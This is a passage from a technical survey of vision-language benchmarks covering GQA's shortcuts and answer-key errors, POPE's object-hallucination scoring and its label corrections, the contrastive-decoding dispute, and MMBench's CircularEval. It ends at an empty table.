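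They also trained BUTD, a model that processes individual objects, once on the balanced GQA questions and once on the unbalanced ones. Overall accuracy on the validation questions was almost the same, at 60.7 and 59.8 percent. On the rarest answers, however, the version trained on balanced questions scored 24.6 percent, while the other scored 18.3 percent, about a quarter lower.

Methods meant to reduce reliance on priors didn't help. One raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP from 40 to 52 percent but lowered its accuracy on GQA-OOD's rare answers from 42 to 32 percent. This is further evidence that such methods had adapted to VQA-CP's reversed answers.

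Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that received a correct list of the objects in each image instead of the image. Its accuracy was nearly the same for rare and common answers. The other models may therefore fall back on common answers largely because they can't identify what is in the image.

### Questions that are easier than their programs

A model may not need several steps to answer a question whose program has several operations. One GQA question is "What color is the umbrella the woman is holding?" Its program would find the woman, move to the umbrella she is holding and return the color. But if the photograph contains only one umbrella, a model can skip the woman and name the umbrella's color.

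It is hard to say how many questions have such shortcuts, but two experiments suggest they are common. *Understanding the Role of Scene Graphs in Visual Question Answering* (Damodaran, Chakravarthy et al., 2021) gave a version of MAC the correct scene graph instead of the image, and it answered 94.5 percent of the validation questions correctly. With all relation names removed from the graphs, it still answered 85.1 percent correctly, although about half of GQA's questions involve relations. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) discarded visual tokens at random. Most of the GQA questions that a model had answered correctly stayed correct in at least eight of ten trials.

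GQA's chains are also short by current standards. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tests whether models can combine facts in problems of increasing size. One model found the exact path in all 400 image problems of size two, but in only 47 of the 400 of size eight. These sizes don't correspond directly to GQA's operations, but the result shows that success on short chains can be a poor predictor of success on longer ones.

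### Errors in the answer key

The generator treats the scene graph as a complete description of the image, but it isn't always complete. One GQA question is "Is there a cup near the plate?", with the reference answer "No, there is a mat near the plate." *CHIRP* (Roger, Humane et al., 2025) lists it among the questions with wrong reference answers. The generator can produce this kind of error if an annotator overlooks a cup. A model is then marked wrong for detecting the cup and right for missing it.

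Hudson and Manning anticipated the problem and used an object detector to confirm that objects were absent from the image. But they trained the detector on Visual Genome, so it may tend to miss the same objects as the annotators.

Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) checked 600 questions from the test-development split by hand and found six kinds of fault (*'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*).

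| Fault | Share of questions | Question | Reference answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or broader term | 9.1% | Who is holding the bat? | batter | "Batsman" is also right |
| Several correct answers | 7.0% | Which place is it? | road | "Street" is also right |
| Wrong reference answer | 6.7% | Do the door and the logo have the same color? | yes | One is white, the other green |
| Unclear which object | 5.8% | Does the person in front of the cabinets have brunette color? | yes | Two people are there |
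| Object not clearly visible | 4.3% | Does the marker look narrow? | yes | There is no marker |
| Singular or plural | 1.0% | Who is wearing the dress? | women | Only one woman is there |

If no question has more than one fault, about a third of the questions are faulty. Most of these don't have a wrong reference answer, but a model can still lose points on them for a reasonable response. Roger and colleagues found wrong reference answers in 9 of 100 questions (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 14.6 percent), which is compatible with Luo and colleagues' figure.

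Roger and colleagues conclude that two models within 3 points of each other on GQA could well be equally good, but the error rate alone doesn't show this, since the errors may lower both scores equally. The errors distort the comparison if, for example, one model detects more of the objects that annotators left out.

To deal with synonyms, Luo and colleagues compiled up to six acceptable alternatives for each reference answer from dictionaries and language models. They used another model to discard alternatives that didn't fit into sentences about the images, and gave partial credit according to how well the rest fitted. LXMERT's GQA score rose from 60.1 to 64.6 percent. On VQAv2, which has ten human answers per question, the same method added less than a point. Some of the GQA gain may come from overly generous alternatives, since the list for "batter" includes "player".

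Training LXMERT to accept the alternative answers raised its score with synonyms allowed to 65.2 percent but lowered its exact-match score to 59.0. Someone who looked only at exact match, the standard GQA score, would have concluded that the training did slight harm.

Wrong reference answers also make it risky to build a harder test from the questions that all models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that, among the ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61 percent had wrong labels, compared with 11 percent of the whole set. Guo didn't test GQA, but a similar concentration of errors seems likely there.

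### The gap between models and people

GQA scores have risen slowly since LXMERT reached 60 percent. In the 2026 comparison of ways to discard visual tokens, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gets 61.9 percent, and LLaVA-1.6 of the same size gets 64.2. LLaVA-1.6 uses up to 2,880 visual tokens per image, compared with 576 for LLaVA-1.5. It gains 6.7 points over LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, but only 2.3 on GQA.

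Wrong reference answers can't explain most of the gap between models' scores and the human score of 89.3 percent, because Hudson and Manning scored people against the same answer key. They do help explain why people don't score closer to 100. The model given the ground-truth scene graphs scored higher than people, although on a different split, probably in part because it repeated the graphs' mistakes while people answered from the photographs.

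The exact wording of answers explains more of the gap. When people typed an answer, Hudson and Manning's test page suggested the most similar entries from GQA's list of 1,878 possible answers, so they could easily replace "batsman" with "batter". Models get only the instruction to answer in a word or phrase, although those trained on GQA data can learn which words the dataset uses. Luo and colleagues' result suggests that synonyms and similar wording differences lower LXMERT's score by about 4 or 5 points, a small part of the 29-point gap.

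Most of the rest seems to come from vision. When Hudson and Manning gave MAC the functional program instead of the written question, its accuracy rose only from 53.8 to 59.7 percent. Correct scene graphs helped far more. In Damodaran and colleagues' experiments, MAC scored about 94 percent on the validation questions with correct graphs, while UNITER, a stronger model that uses the image, scored 69 percent. With graphs generated by a vision model, MAC scored only about 55 percent. The generated graphs contained most of the objects but very few of the correct relations.

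These models are older than LLaVA, so the proportions may have changed. In a small check on a more recent model, Roger and colleagues graded LLaVA-1.5's answers to their 100 GQA questions by hand, and GQA's automatic scoring matched their grades on 75 percent of the answers.

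## Object hallucination: POPE

Object hallucination means asserting that an object is in an image when it is not. If a photograph shows a plate and a glass on a table, a model that mentions a fork has hallucinated an object. A model that gets the color of the glass, the number of plates or the objects' positions wrong has instead made an attribute, count or relation error. Li and colleagues designed POPE to test only for invented objects and left those other errors for later work. Overlooking the glass isn't hallucination either, but POPE's main score also penalizes it.

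### Counting invented objects in captions

When Li and colleagues began, the usual measure was CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues had published in 2018. A program finds the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with the annotations of the image. It then computes two scores, one per object and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

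Suppose one caption mentions a dog, a frisbee and a bench, but the image has no bench. Another caption mentions a bus and a car, and both are in its image. One of the five mentioned objects is invented, so $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 20 percent. One of the two captions includes an invented object, so $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is 50 percent.

Li and colleagues found that these scores depend heavily on the prompt. When they asked LLaVA to "Generate a short caption of the image", its $\text{CHAIR}_I$ was 10.5 percent. When they asked it to "Provide a brief description of the given image", its $\text{CHAIR}_I$ was 18.8 percent, and its $\text{CHAIR}_S$ rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. The second prompt also reversed the order of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT. On $\text{CHAIR}_I$, LLaVA did slightly better with the first prompt (10.5 against 11.1 percent) and slightly worse with the second (18.8 against 18.2 percent).

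Some of this is a real change in behavior rather than a fault in the measure. LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average, and a longer caption is more likely to include details the model has low confidence in. A model can also do well on CHAIR by writing very short captions. InstructBLIP scored 2.6 and 2.5 percent on $\text{CHAIR}_I$ with captions of about eight words.

### How POPE chooses its questions

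POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) avoids captions and asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Li and colleagues took 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with several annotated objects, and wrote six questions for each. Three ask about objects that are in the image and three about objects that are not. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which give POPE its three settings:

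- **Random:** any three COCO objects that the image lacks.
- **Popular:** the three most common objects in the dataset that the image lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

For a photograph of a laptop on a desk, the question might be about a zebra in the random setting, a person in the popular setting, or a computer mouse in the adversarial setting.

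The popular and adversarial settings reflect the kinds of objects that models hallucinated in their captions. In four models, between 42 and 55 percent of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in COCO. In images with a dining table, between 56 and 66 percent were among the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables. Li and colleagues suspect that models learn these associations from their training examples, many of which describe COCO images. The correlation fits that explanation, but a model that learned about dining tables from other data might also guess common objects.

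POPE needs a list of the objects in each image. For images from A-OKVQA and GQA, Li and colleagues got this list from SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool. When they also used SEEM on the COCO images, in place of human annotations, MiniGPT-4's score in the adversarial setting fell from 71.4 to 62.7. They attribute the drop to SEEM's finer division of images into objects. POPE scores based on SEEM's labels aren't comparable with scores based on human annotations.

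### F1 and the yes rate

A yes-or-no test has four possible outcomes. A "yes" is a true positive (TP) if the object is there and a false positive (FP) if it is not. A "no" is a false negative (FN) if the object is there and a true negative (TN) if it is not. The false positives are the hallucinations. POPE's measures combine these counts:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

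$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}, \qquad \text{Yes rate} = \frac{TP + FP}{TP + FP + FN + TN}$$

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of objects in the image that the model confirms when asked. Li and colleagues describe these two measures loosely, but their reported scores follow the standard formulas. They chose F1 as the main score.

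A model that answers "yes" to every question has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, because half the objects are present. Its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.667$$

An F1 of 66.7 therefore requires no vision at all. Random guessing gives about 50, and answering "no" every time gives 0. Several of the 2023 models were close to the always-yes result, as their scores in the adversarial setting show:

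| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7 | 50.3 | 99.3 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA | 50.8 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 74.4 | 67.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

With the short-caption prompt, about 90 percent of the objects LLaVA mentioned were in the image, so it could evidently recognize objects better than its POPE score suggests. That score mostly reflects a tendency to answer "yes".

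F1 also gives overlooked objects the same weight as invented ones. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models and averaged their results over the three settings. InternVL2.5-26B had the highest F1, 90.1, although it answered "yes" for 14 percent of the absent objects. The larger InternVL2.5-78B did so for only 4 percent, but came twelfth with 88.7 because it overlooked more of the present objects. The false positive rate is therefore a better measure than F1 of how often a model invents objects.

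### Stability across prompts

Li and colleagues presented POPE as more stable than CHAIR. They asked LLaVA the POPE questions in four wordings, including "Does the image contain a…" and "Can you see a…", and the model's F1 averaged 67.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Over four caption prompts, its $\text{CHAIR}_I$ averaged 13.9 with a standard deviation of 3.2.

This is weak evidence because the experiment covered only LLaVA, which answered "yes" to 95 percent of the questions with the standard wording, even in the random setting. A model that always answers "yes" gets the same F1 however the question is worded, and LLaVA's F1 with one of the four wordings was exactly that score, 66.67. A test of stability would need a model whose answers depend on the image, such as InstructBLIP. Also, in all four wordings "yes" meant that the object was present, so the experiment could not separate seeing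 an object from agreeing with the question.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, made that separation by applying methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires to six hallucination benchmarks, with 20 versions of nine models. When they repeated POPE with a different random seed, the two sets of accuracy scores correlated at 0.9996, so the test is highly repeatable. When they reworded the questions so that the right answer flipped between "yes" and "no", the correlation with the original scores was only 0.36.

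Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79 percent on the original questions to 50 percent on the reversed ones. It answered "yes" to 33 percent of the original questions, so if its answers were consistent, it would have answered "yes" to about 67 percent of the reversed ones, but it did so for only 2 percent. Another model, Otter, answered "yes" about three-quarters of the time in both versions, and its accuracy fell from 66 to 46 percent.

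Some of the disagreement may come from language rather than vision, since a negated question is harder to understand. A model could recognize every object and still fail the reversed test. But the result shows that a model's POPE score depends on its answering habits as well as on how well it recognizes objects, and that accuracy alone can't separate the two.

The same study reports a "criterion validity" of 0.96 for POPE, meaning the correlation between automatic and human scoring of the same answers. This correlation is high because a program can easily recognize a "yes" or a "no", and it does not show that POPE predicts hallucination in captions. MMHal-Bench, which uses free-form answers graded by GPT-4, was much more consistent than POPE under rewording, with a correlation of 0.88.

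### From yes-or-no answers to free text

Most people ask these models for descriptions and explanations, so POPE is useful mainly if its results also reflect how much a model hallucinates in free text. Li and colleagues checked this with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which they chose because both models gave a fairly balanced mix of "yes" and "no" answers.

| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
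| Objects to which the model answered "no" | 1,303 | 1,445 |
| Of these, objects mentioned in its captions | 0 | 5 |
| Objects mentioned in its captions | 664 | 1,034 |
| Of these, objects to which it answered "yes" | 664 | 961 |

The agreement is good, but the check is easier to pass than it looks. InstructBLIP writes short captions, so it would rarely mention an absent object anyway. Most of the mentioned objects were probably in the images, and answering "yes" about those reveals little about hallucination. A more demanding check would test a model only on the objects it had invented in its captions. The original check also left out the models that nearly always answered "yes".

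Both tests ranked InstructBLIP first and MiniGPT-4 second among the five 2023 models, so POPE can separate models that are far apart, though smaller differences are less certain. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) used open language models to find hallucinated objects in the free-form answers of many vision-language models. Most of the recent benchmarks instead test for hallucinations in answers to narrow questions about particular objects. *THRONE* concludes that improvements on existing metrics do not lead to fewer hallucinations in free-form answers.

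AMBER, another benchmark, uses yes-or-no questions in one part and captions in the other. It covers 337 kinds of objects, compared with COCO's 80, according to Fieback, Balar and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*. With COCO annotations alone, CHAIR can't count an invented lamp, because COCO has no category for lamps. Fieback and colleagues also report coverage, the share of the labeled objects that a caption mentions, to catch models that avoid errors by saying little.

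Hallucination scores based on captions also depend on the prompt's wording, as those based on yes-or-no questions do. When Yan and colleagues changed "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image", the length of some models' captions changed greatly. On AMBER, the correlation between scores from the original and reworded prompts was 0.53 for captions and 0.36 for yes-or-no questions.

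### Attributes and paired questions

A model can recognize a fence and still be wrong about its color. Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, extended POPE to cover such errors. For each of up to 994 COCO images, they asked two questions about objects and four about attributes, which were limited to color, material and shape. In the random setting, three models with about 7 billion parameters gave these results:

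| Model | Accuracy on objects | Yes rate on objects | Accuracy on attributes | Yes rate on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.8 | 93 | 57.2 | 45 |
| LLaVA | 80.9 | 62 | 66.6 | 51 |
| InstructBLIP | 85.8 | 55 | 72.2 | 37 |

LLaVA and InstructBLIP were about 14 points less accurate on attributes than on objects, and between 8 and 13 points less accurate in the other settings. mPLUG-Owl did slightly better on attributes, but only because it answered "yes" to nearly every question about objects.

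The models leaned toward "yes" on questions about objects and mostly toward "no" on questions about attributes. A change that made a model less likely to say "yes" could therefore improve its answers about objects while making its answers about attributes worse. POPE would not detect the decline because it tests only whether objects are present.

Pham and Schott also asked about attributes that belonged to something else in the picture, such as whether a road sign was green when only a tree was. They call this the hardest setting for all three models, but their figures show this only for InstructBLIP, whose overall accuracy was 67.5 percent, compared with 70.0 percent in the setting based on co-occurrence. The other two models each scored slightly lower in another setting.

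Attribute labels also raise problems that object labels don't. In one example, a model said a fence was metal, not iron. The reference answer was iron, so the response counted as an error, although it described the fence reasonably well.

Pairing questions is another way to control for a preference for "yes". MME, a benchmark with 14 subtasks, has one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" for every image. Part of its score counts only the images for which a model gets both right, much as Goyal and colleagues counted VQAv2's balanced pairs. HallusionBench also uses pairs of yes-or-no questions, which experts wrote to test finer distinctions than the presence of an object. POPE balances "yes" and "no" answers overall but scores each question separately.

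### Errors in the labels

POPE takes its reference answers from COCO's annotations and assumes that any unlabeled object is absent. Neuhaus and Hein checked these answers by hand. Two people looked at all 500 images and agreed on a new label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| POPE's reference answer | Setting | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three | 9.3% | 13.8% |
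| No | Random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The "yes" questions are the same in all three settings, so they have only one set of error rates. Most of their errors involve things that look alike or belong together. For example, COCO's annotators labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. In the "no" questions, errors usually occurred because the annotators missed something inconspicuous, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

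Yan and colleagues independently checked a sample of POPE questions and judged 84 percent valid, close to the figure of about 85 percent that Neuhaus and Hein's results imply for the three settings combined.

The errors favor models that tend to answer "yes". If COCO wrongly lists a motorcycle in an image, a model that answers "yes" gets credit for a hallucination, and a model that correctly answers "no" loses a point. To remove this advantage, Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and called the result RePOPE. The ranking by average F1 changed considerably. The table shows six of the 17 models, with their ranks in brackets.

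| Model | Yes rate on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5 | 90.0 (2) | 94.1 (3) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2 | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2 | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

The ranks exaggerate the change somewhat, because only 1.4 points separated the top twelve models on POPE. Still, InternVL2.5-78B went from 1.4 points behind InternVL2.5-26B to 2.8 points ahead of it. Correct labels also revealed more hallucinations. In the random setting, false positives nearly doubled for most models, rising from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B.

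After the corrections, objects are present in only about 43 percent of the questions, so a yes rate of 50 percent no longer indicates balance. Always answering "yes" now gives an F1 of about 60 instead of 66.7.

*SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, November 2026) shows how much label errors can matter when a model is already good. In its system, a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answers first and may propose a region to examine more closely. If it proposes no region and is at least 98 percent confident, the system accepts its answer. On POPE, the system accepted 3,899 answers this way, of which 234 were wrong according to the original labels. RePOPE reverses the label in 137 of these 234 cases and drops another 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 apparent errors. With these changes, accuracy on the accepted answers rises from 94 to 98 percent.

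These proportions don't apply to all of the model's errors, because Ding and Zhang looked only at confident answers, and a confident answer that contradicts the label is more likely than most to reveal a wrong label. The 234 cases also contain fewer than 234 distinct questions. In 225 of them, the model said an object was absent when POPE lists it as present. The three settings share those questions, so the 225 cases are probably about 75 questions counted three times.

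POPE scores can still reflect large changes in a model's behavior. In the same study, DeepEyes-7B answered 87.3 percent of the adversarial questions correctly when it looked at the whole image once, but 81.8 percent when it could zoom in repeatedly. Ding and Zhang observe that models tend to report absent objects when they look at an enlarged region. Unanswered questions also counted as wrong, so hallucination may not explain the whole drop.

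Correcting the labels doesn't make the questions harder. Even on RePOPE, many models confirm more than 90 percent of the present objects and reject more than 90 percent of the absent ones. Neuhaus and Hein therefore recommend adding other tests, such as DASH-B (Augustin et al., 2025), which has the same format as POPE but asks about absent objects that are harder to reject.

### The dispute over contrastive decoding

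POPE's most common use in research is to test methods for reducing hallucination. One popular family, contrastive decoding, changes how a model picks its words and needs no further training. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the model processes the question twice, once with the real image $v$ and once with a version $v^*$ blurred by noise. For each possible next word $y$, the method combines the two scores $z$:

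$$z_{\text{new}}(y) = (1 + \alpha)\, z(y \mid v) - \alpha\, z(y \mid v^*)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With a noisy image, the model should depend more on its language priors, so subtracting the noisy-image score should remove the priors' influence. Related methods distort the instruction (ICD) or keep only the least informative visual tokens (SID).

These methods often raise POPE scores, but Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the gains are unrelated to hallucination. They found that LLaVA-1.5 mostly answers "no" when the image is noisy. Subtracting the noisy-image scores therefore pushes the answer toward "yes", whatever the real image shows.

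Whether this helps depends on the model's initial yes rate. On the random COCO questions, VCD raised the 7-billion-parameter model's yes rate from 39.2 to 46.4 percent and its accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On adversarial questions about GQA images, VCD raised the yes rate from 54.0 to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

To test this explanation, they built two sham methods that could not plausibly reduce hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The results below are for the same model on COCO, with the yes rate in brackets.

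| Method | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 87.1 (39.2) | 83.6 (42.6) |
| VCD | 88.6 (46.4) | 81.9 (53.1) |
| SID | 87.9 (42.4) | 82.3 (47.9) |
| Sham: added sentence | 87.6 (40.2) | 83.7 (44.0) |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6 (44.2) | 83.6 (50.1) |

The second sham method beat VCD in both settings. A general shift toward "yes" can raise accuracy because the model misses fewer objects, but it can't reduce the number of objects the model hallucinates and may increase it.

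Yin and colleagues also criticize the baseline in many papers, which is sampling, where the model draws each word at random according to its probability. If "no" has a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, sampling gives "yes" about one time in eleven. Contrastive methods discard unlikely words, often those with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. In this example that removes "yes", so the model always answers "no", as it would under greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word.

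On the GQA questions, this rule alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 for full VCD. Yin and colleagues say the rule accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain, but from their figures the share appears to be between half and nine-tenths, depending on the model and setting.

VCD improved a POPE score but made free text worse. Under greedy decoding, it raised $\text{CHAIR}_S$, the share of captions that contain an invented object, from 21.6 to 25.4 percent.

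Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the criticism by measuring LLaVA-1.5's margin between "yes" and "no" on each of the 9,000 COCO questions in the three settings, and how far each method moved it. In 257 cases, the model had wrongly answered "yes" and VCD should have pushed it toward "no". VCD pushed it further toward "yes" in 96.5 percent of those cases.

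They then replaced the methods with a single number, which they added to the margin of every question regardless of the image. The best number gave 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 85.5 for the unchanged model, 85.0 for VCD and 85.9 for SID, the best of the three contrastive methods. They chose this number using the same questions on which they reported its accuracy, which slightly inflates the result. They also tried applying VCD's average shift to every question, which required no tuning and gave 86.5 percent, so the variation in VCD's shifts between questions was lowering its accuracy.

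In captions, random noise of similar size gave a lower (better) $\text{CHAIR}_S$ than VCD, 51.4 percent against 57.2, and plain greedy decoding gave the lowest, 50.0. These scores are more than twice those that Yin and colleagues report for the same model, possibly because the captions were longer, so scores are comparable only within each study.

No direct reply seems to have appeared, and the criticism doesn't apply equally to every method called "contrastive". Fieback and colleagues, who published in the same month as Yin and colleagues, subtract the output of a detector they trained to recognize hallucinated words. They report F1 gains on POPE of up to 23 points, and up to 5.7 points less hallucination in open-ended answers, which a preference for "yes" would not explain. But their main baseline is a form of sampling, so part of the improvement may still come from more predictable word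 choice.

Later papers vary in how much they report. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) still uses sampling and reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) adds the gap in the yes rate, which makes a general shift toward yes or no easier to spot. But a smaller gap is not in itself evidence of less hallucination, since adding a constant to every answer can also shrink the gap.

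The label errors complicate the dispute because both critical studies used POPE's original labels. According to RePOPE, the object is clearly present in about 39 percent of the COCO questions, and another 9 percent are ambiguous. LLaVA-1.5's yes rate of 41 percent falls within the resulting range of 39 to 48 percent. The apparent bias toward "no" may therefore consist partly of correct answers to mislabeled questions, and some of the accuracy gained on POPE by shifting toward "yes" may come from saying that absent objects are present.

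## A profile of abilities by multiple choice: MMBench

While POPE tests a single, narrow ability, MMBench tests twenty and scores each one separately, so its main result is a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses. All its questions are multiple choice, which avoids most of the trouble that synonyms cause in VQAv2 and GQA. But a model may favor certain letters or not answer with a letter at all.

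### Twenty abilities in six groups

MMBench divides abilities into perception and reasoning, then into six groups, and then into twenty individual abilities. Liu and colleagues compiled 10 to 20 example questions for each ability, and student volunteers then added more. Each ability has at least 125 of the 3,217 questions. The table shows how two models scored on the test split in 2024.

| Group | Abilities | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max |
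|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | Style, scene, emotion, quality and topic of the whole image | 77.6 | 74.8 |
| Fine-grained perception, single objects | Object localization, attributes, celebrities and landmarks, reading text | 73.8 | 87.2 |
| Fine-grained perception, several objects | Spatial relationships, comparing attributes, actions | 71.5 | 67.0 |
| Attribute reasoning | Physical properties, functions of objects, people's occupations | 85.3 | 85.3 |
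| Relation reasoning | Social, physical and natural relations | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Logical reasoning | Understanding charts, tables and code; predicting what happens next | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| All questions | | 74.3 | 75.4 |

Qwen-VL-Max scores about 1 point higher than GPT-4V overall. It leads by 13 points on single objects but trails by almost 9 on logical reasoning, so GPT-4V is probably the better choice for reading charts.

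The profiles also showed that all the models were bad at judging brightness or sharpness, reading even fairly simple tables and diagrams, and working out where objects are in relation to each other. The best model trained only on open data fell behind the proprietary ones mainly on structured images, such as tables, and on questions that require outside knowledge.

A large change in one group can barely change the overall score. Logical reasoning includes only two of the twenty abilities and therefore about a tenth of the questions, so a fall of 10 points there lowers the overall score by only about 1 point. Anyone checking whether a change has damaged a model should look at the whole profile. *When LLaVA Meets Objects* (2026), a paper on using fewer visual tokens, gives scores by category for its own model and for LLaVA-1.5, each with only 29 visual tokens.

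### Whether the labels name distinct abilities

Some of MMBench's sample questions raise doubts about its categories. Counting apples and bananas comes under object localization, but counting the tennis balls on a racket comes under physical relations. One question under spatial relationships is about which country lies north of another on a map, and a model could partly answer it from knowledge of geography.

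If two labels stand for the same ability, models that rank high on one should also rank high on the other. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, used this idea to calculate the redundancy of each ability $X_i$ in MMBench version 1.1:

$$\rho(X_i) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \text{corr}(R_i, R_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of abilities and $R_i$ is the ranking of the models on ability $i$. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They did the calculation separately for the 50 models with the highest MMBench scores and the 50 with the lowest.

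Among the weak models, most pairs of abilities had correlations above 0.6. Among the strong models, the correlations were noticeably lower, though some pairs were still correlated, such as recognizing an image's emotion and social relations. Celebrity recognition, which depends more on knowledge than on perception, was largely independent of the other abilities.

Zhang and colleagues think that weak models improve at everything at once as their basic skills develop, while strong models already have those skills and differ in harder ones. This is plausible, but the method could also account for some of the difference. If the top 50 models have similar overall scores, chance affects their rankings on each ability more, which alone lowers the correlations.

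High correlations across models also don't show that two abilities would change together within one model. Both abilities may be higher in better models because those models are usually trained on more data of every kind. Compressing a model could still damage one ability without affecting the other.

Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain many scores. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found six factors behind a range of vision-language tests, with reading text in images separate from multi-step reasoning. For language models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. MMBench's twenty labels may therefore be more than the data can support, although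 neither analysis examined those categories.

There is also some direct evidence that abilities can move against the overall trend. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared smaller and larger models from the same families question by question. MMBench accounted for 282 of the comparisons, or 47 pairs of models on each of the six groups. In 14 of these, the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions. Coarse perception showed this pattern in three of the four model families.

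These 14 cases may be weaker evidence than they appear. Saxena and colleagues count 4,329 questions in the development split, more than the whole benchmark contains, so they probably counted each reordering of the answer options as a separate question. If so, a lead of five questions could come from as few as two distinct ones.

### CircularEval

Multiple choice makes guessing easy, and many models favor a particular letter. To deal with both problems, Liu and colleagues ask each question several times, moving the first option to the end of the list each time. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly every time. They call this rule CircularEval.

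Their example is the question "How many apples are there in the image?", to which the correct answer is 4:

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Model's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A (4) | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D (4) | Right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | B (1) | Wrong |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B (4) | Right |

The model fails the item even though it answered correctly three times out of four. In practice, the evaluation can stop after the third pass, which keeps the computation below four times that of ordinary testing.

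A model that guesses independently on each pass would get a question with four options right with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

A model that always answers "A" scores zero, because the correct option is in first place on only one pass.

The chance level for the whole benchmark is higher than 0.4 percent because some questions have only two or three options. With two options, random guessing succeeds on both passes 25 percent of the time. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, count 1,292 items in the development split and 4,876 passes. From these numbers, the chance level must be between about 1 and 3 percent, depending on the mix of two-option and three-option questions.

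CircularEval offers less protection against consistent guessing. Suppose a model can't see the apples but always picks "4" because pictures of apples often show four. It will pick "4" in every order and pass the item. A model that guesses this way without any useful knowledge would still get about 25 percent of four-option items right.

### Inability or inconsistency

CircularEval lowers every model's score, but by very different amounts. The table compares CircularEval scores on the development split with single-pass scores, for which each question is asked once. The last column shows what the single-pass score would be if a model knew the answers to all the items it passed under CircularEval and guessed on the rest. Because some questions have fewer than four options, a single guess succeeds about 27 percent of the time.

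| Model | CircularEval | Single pass | Single pass expected from knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
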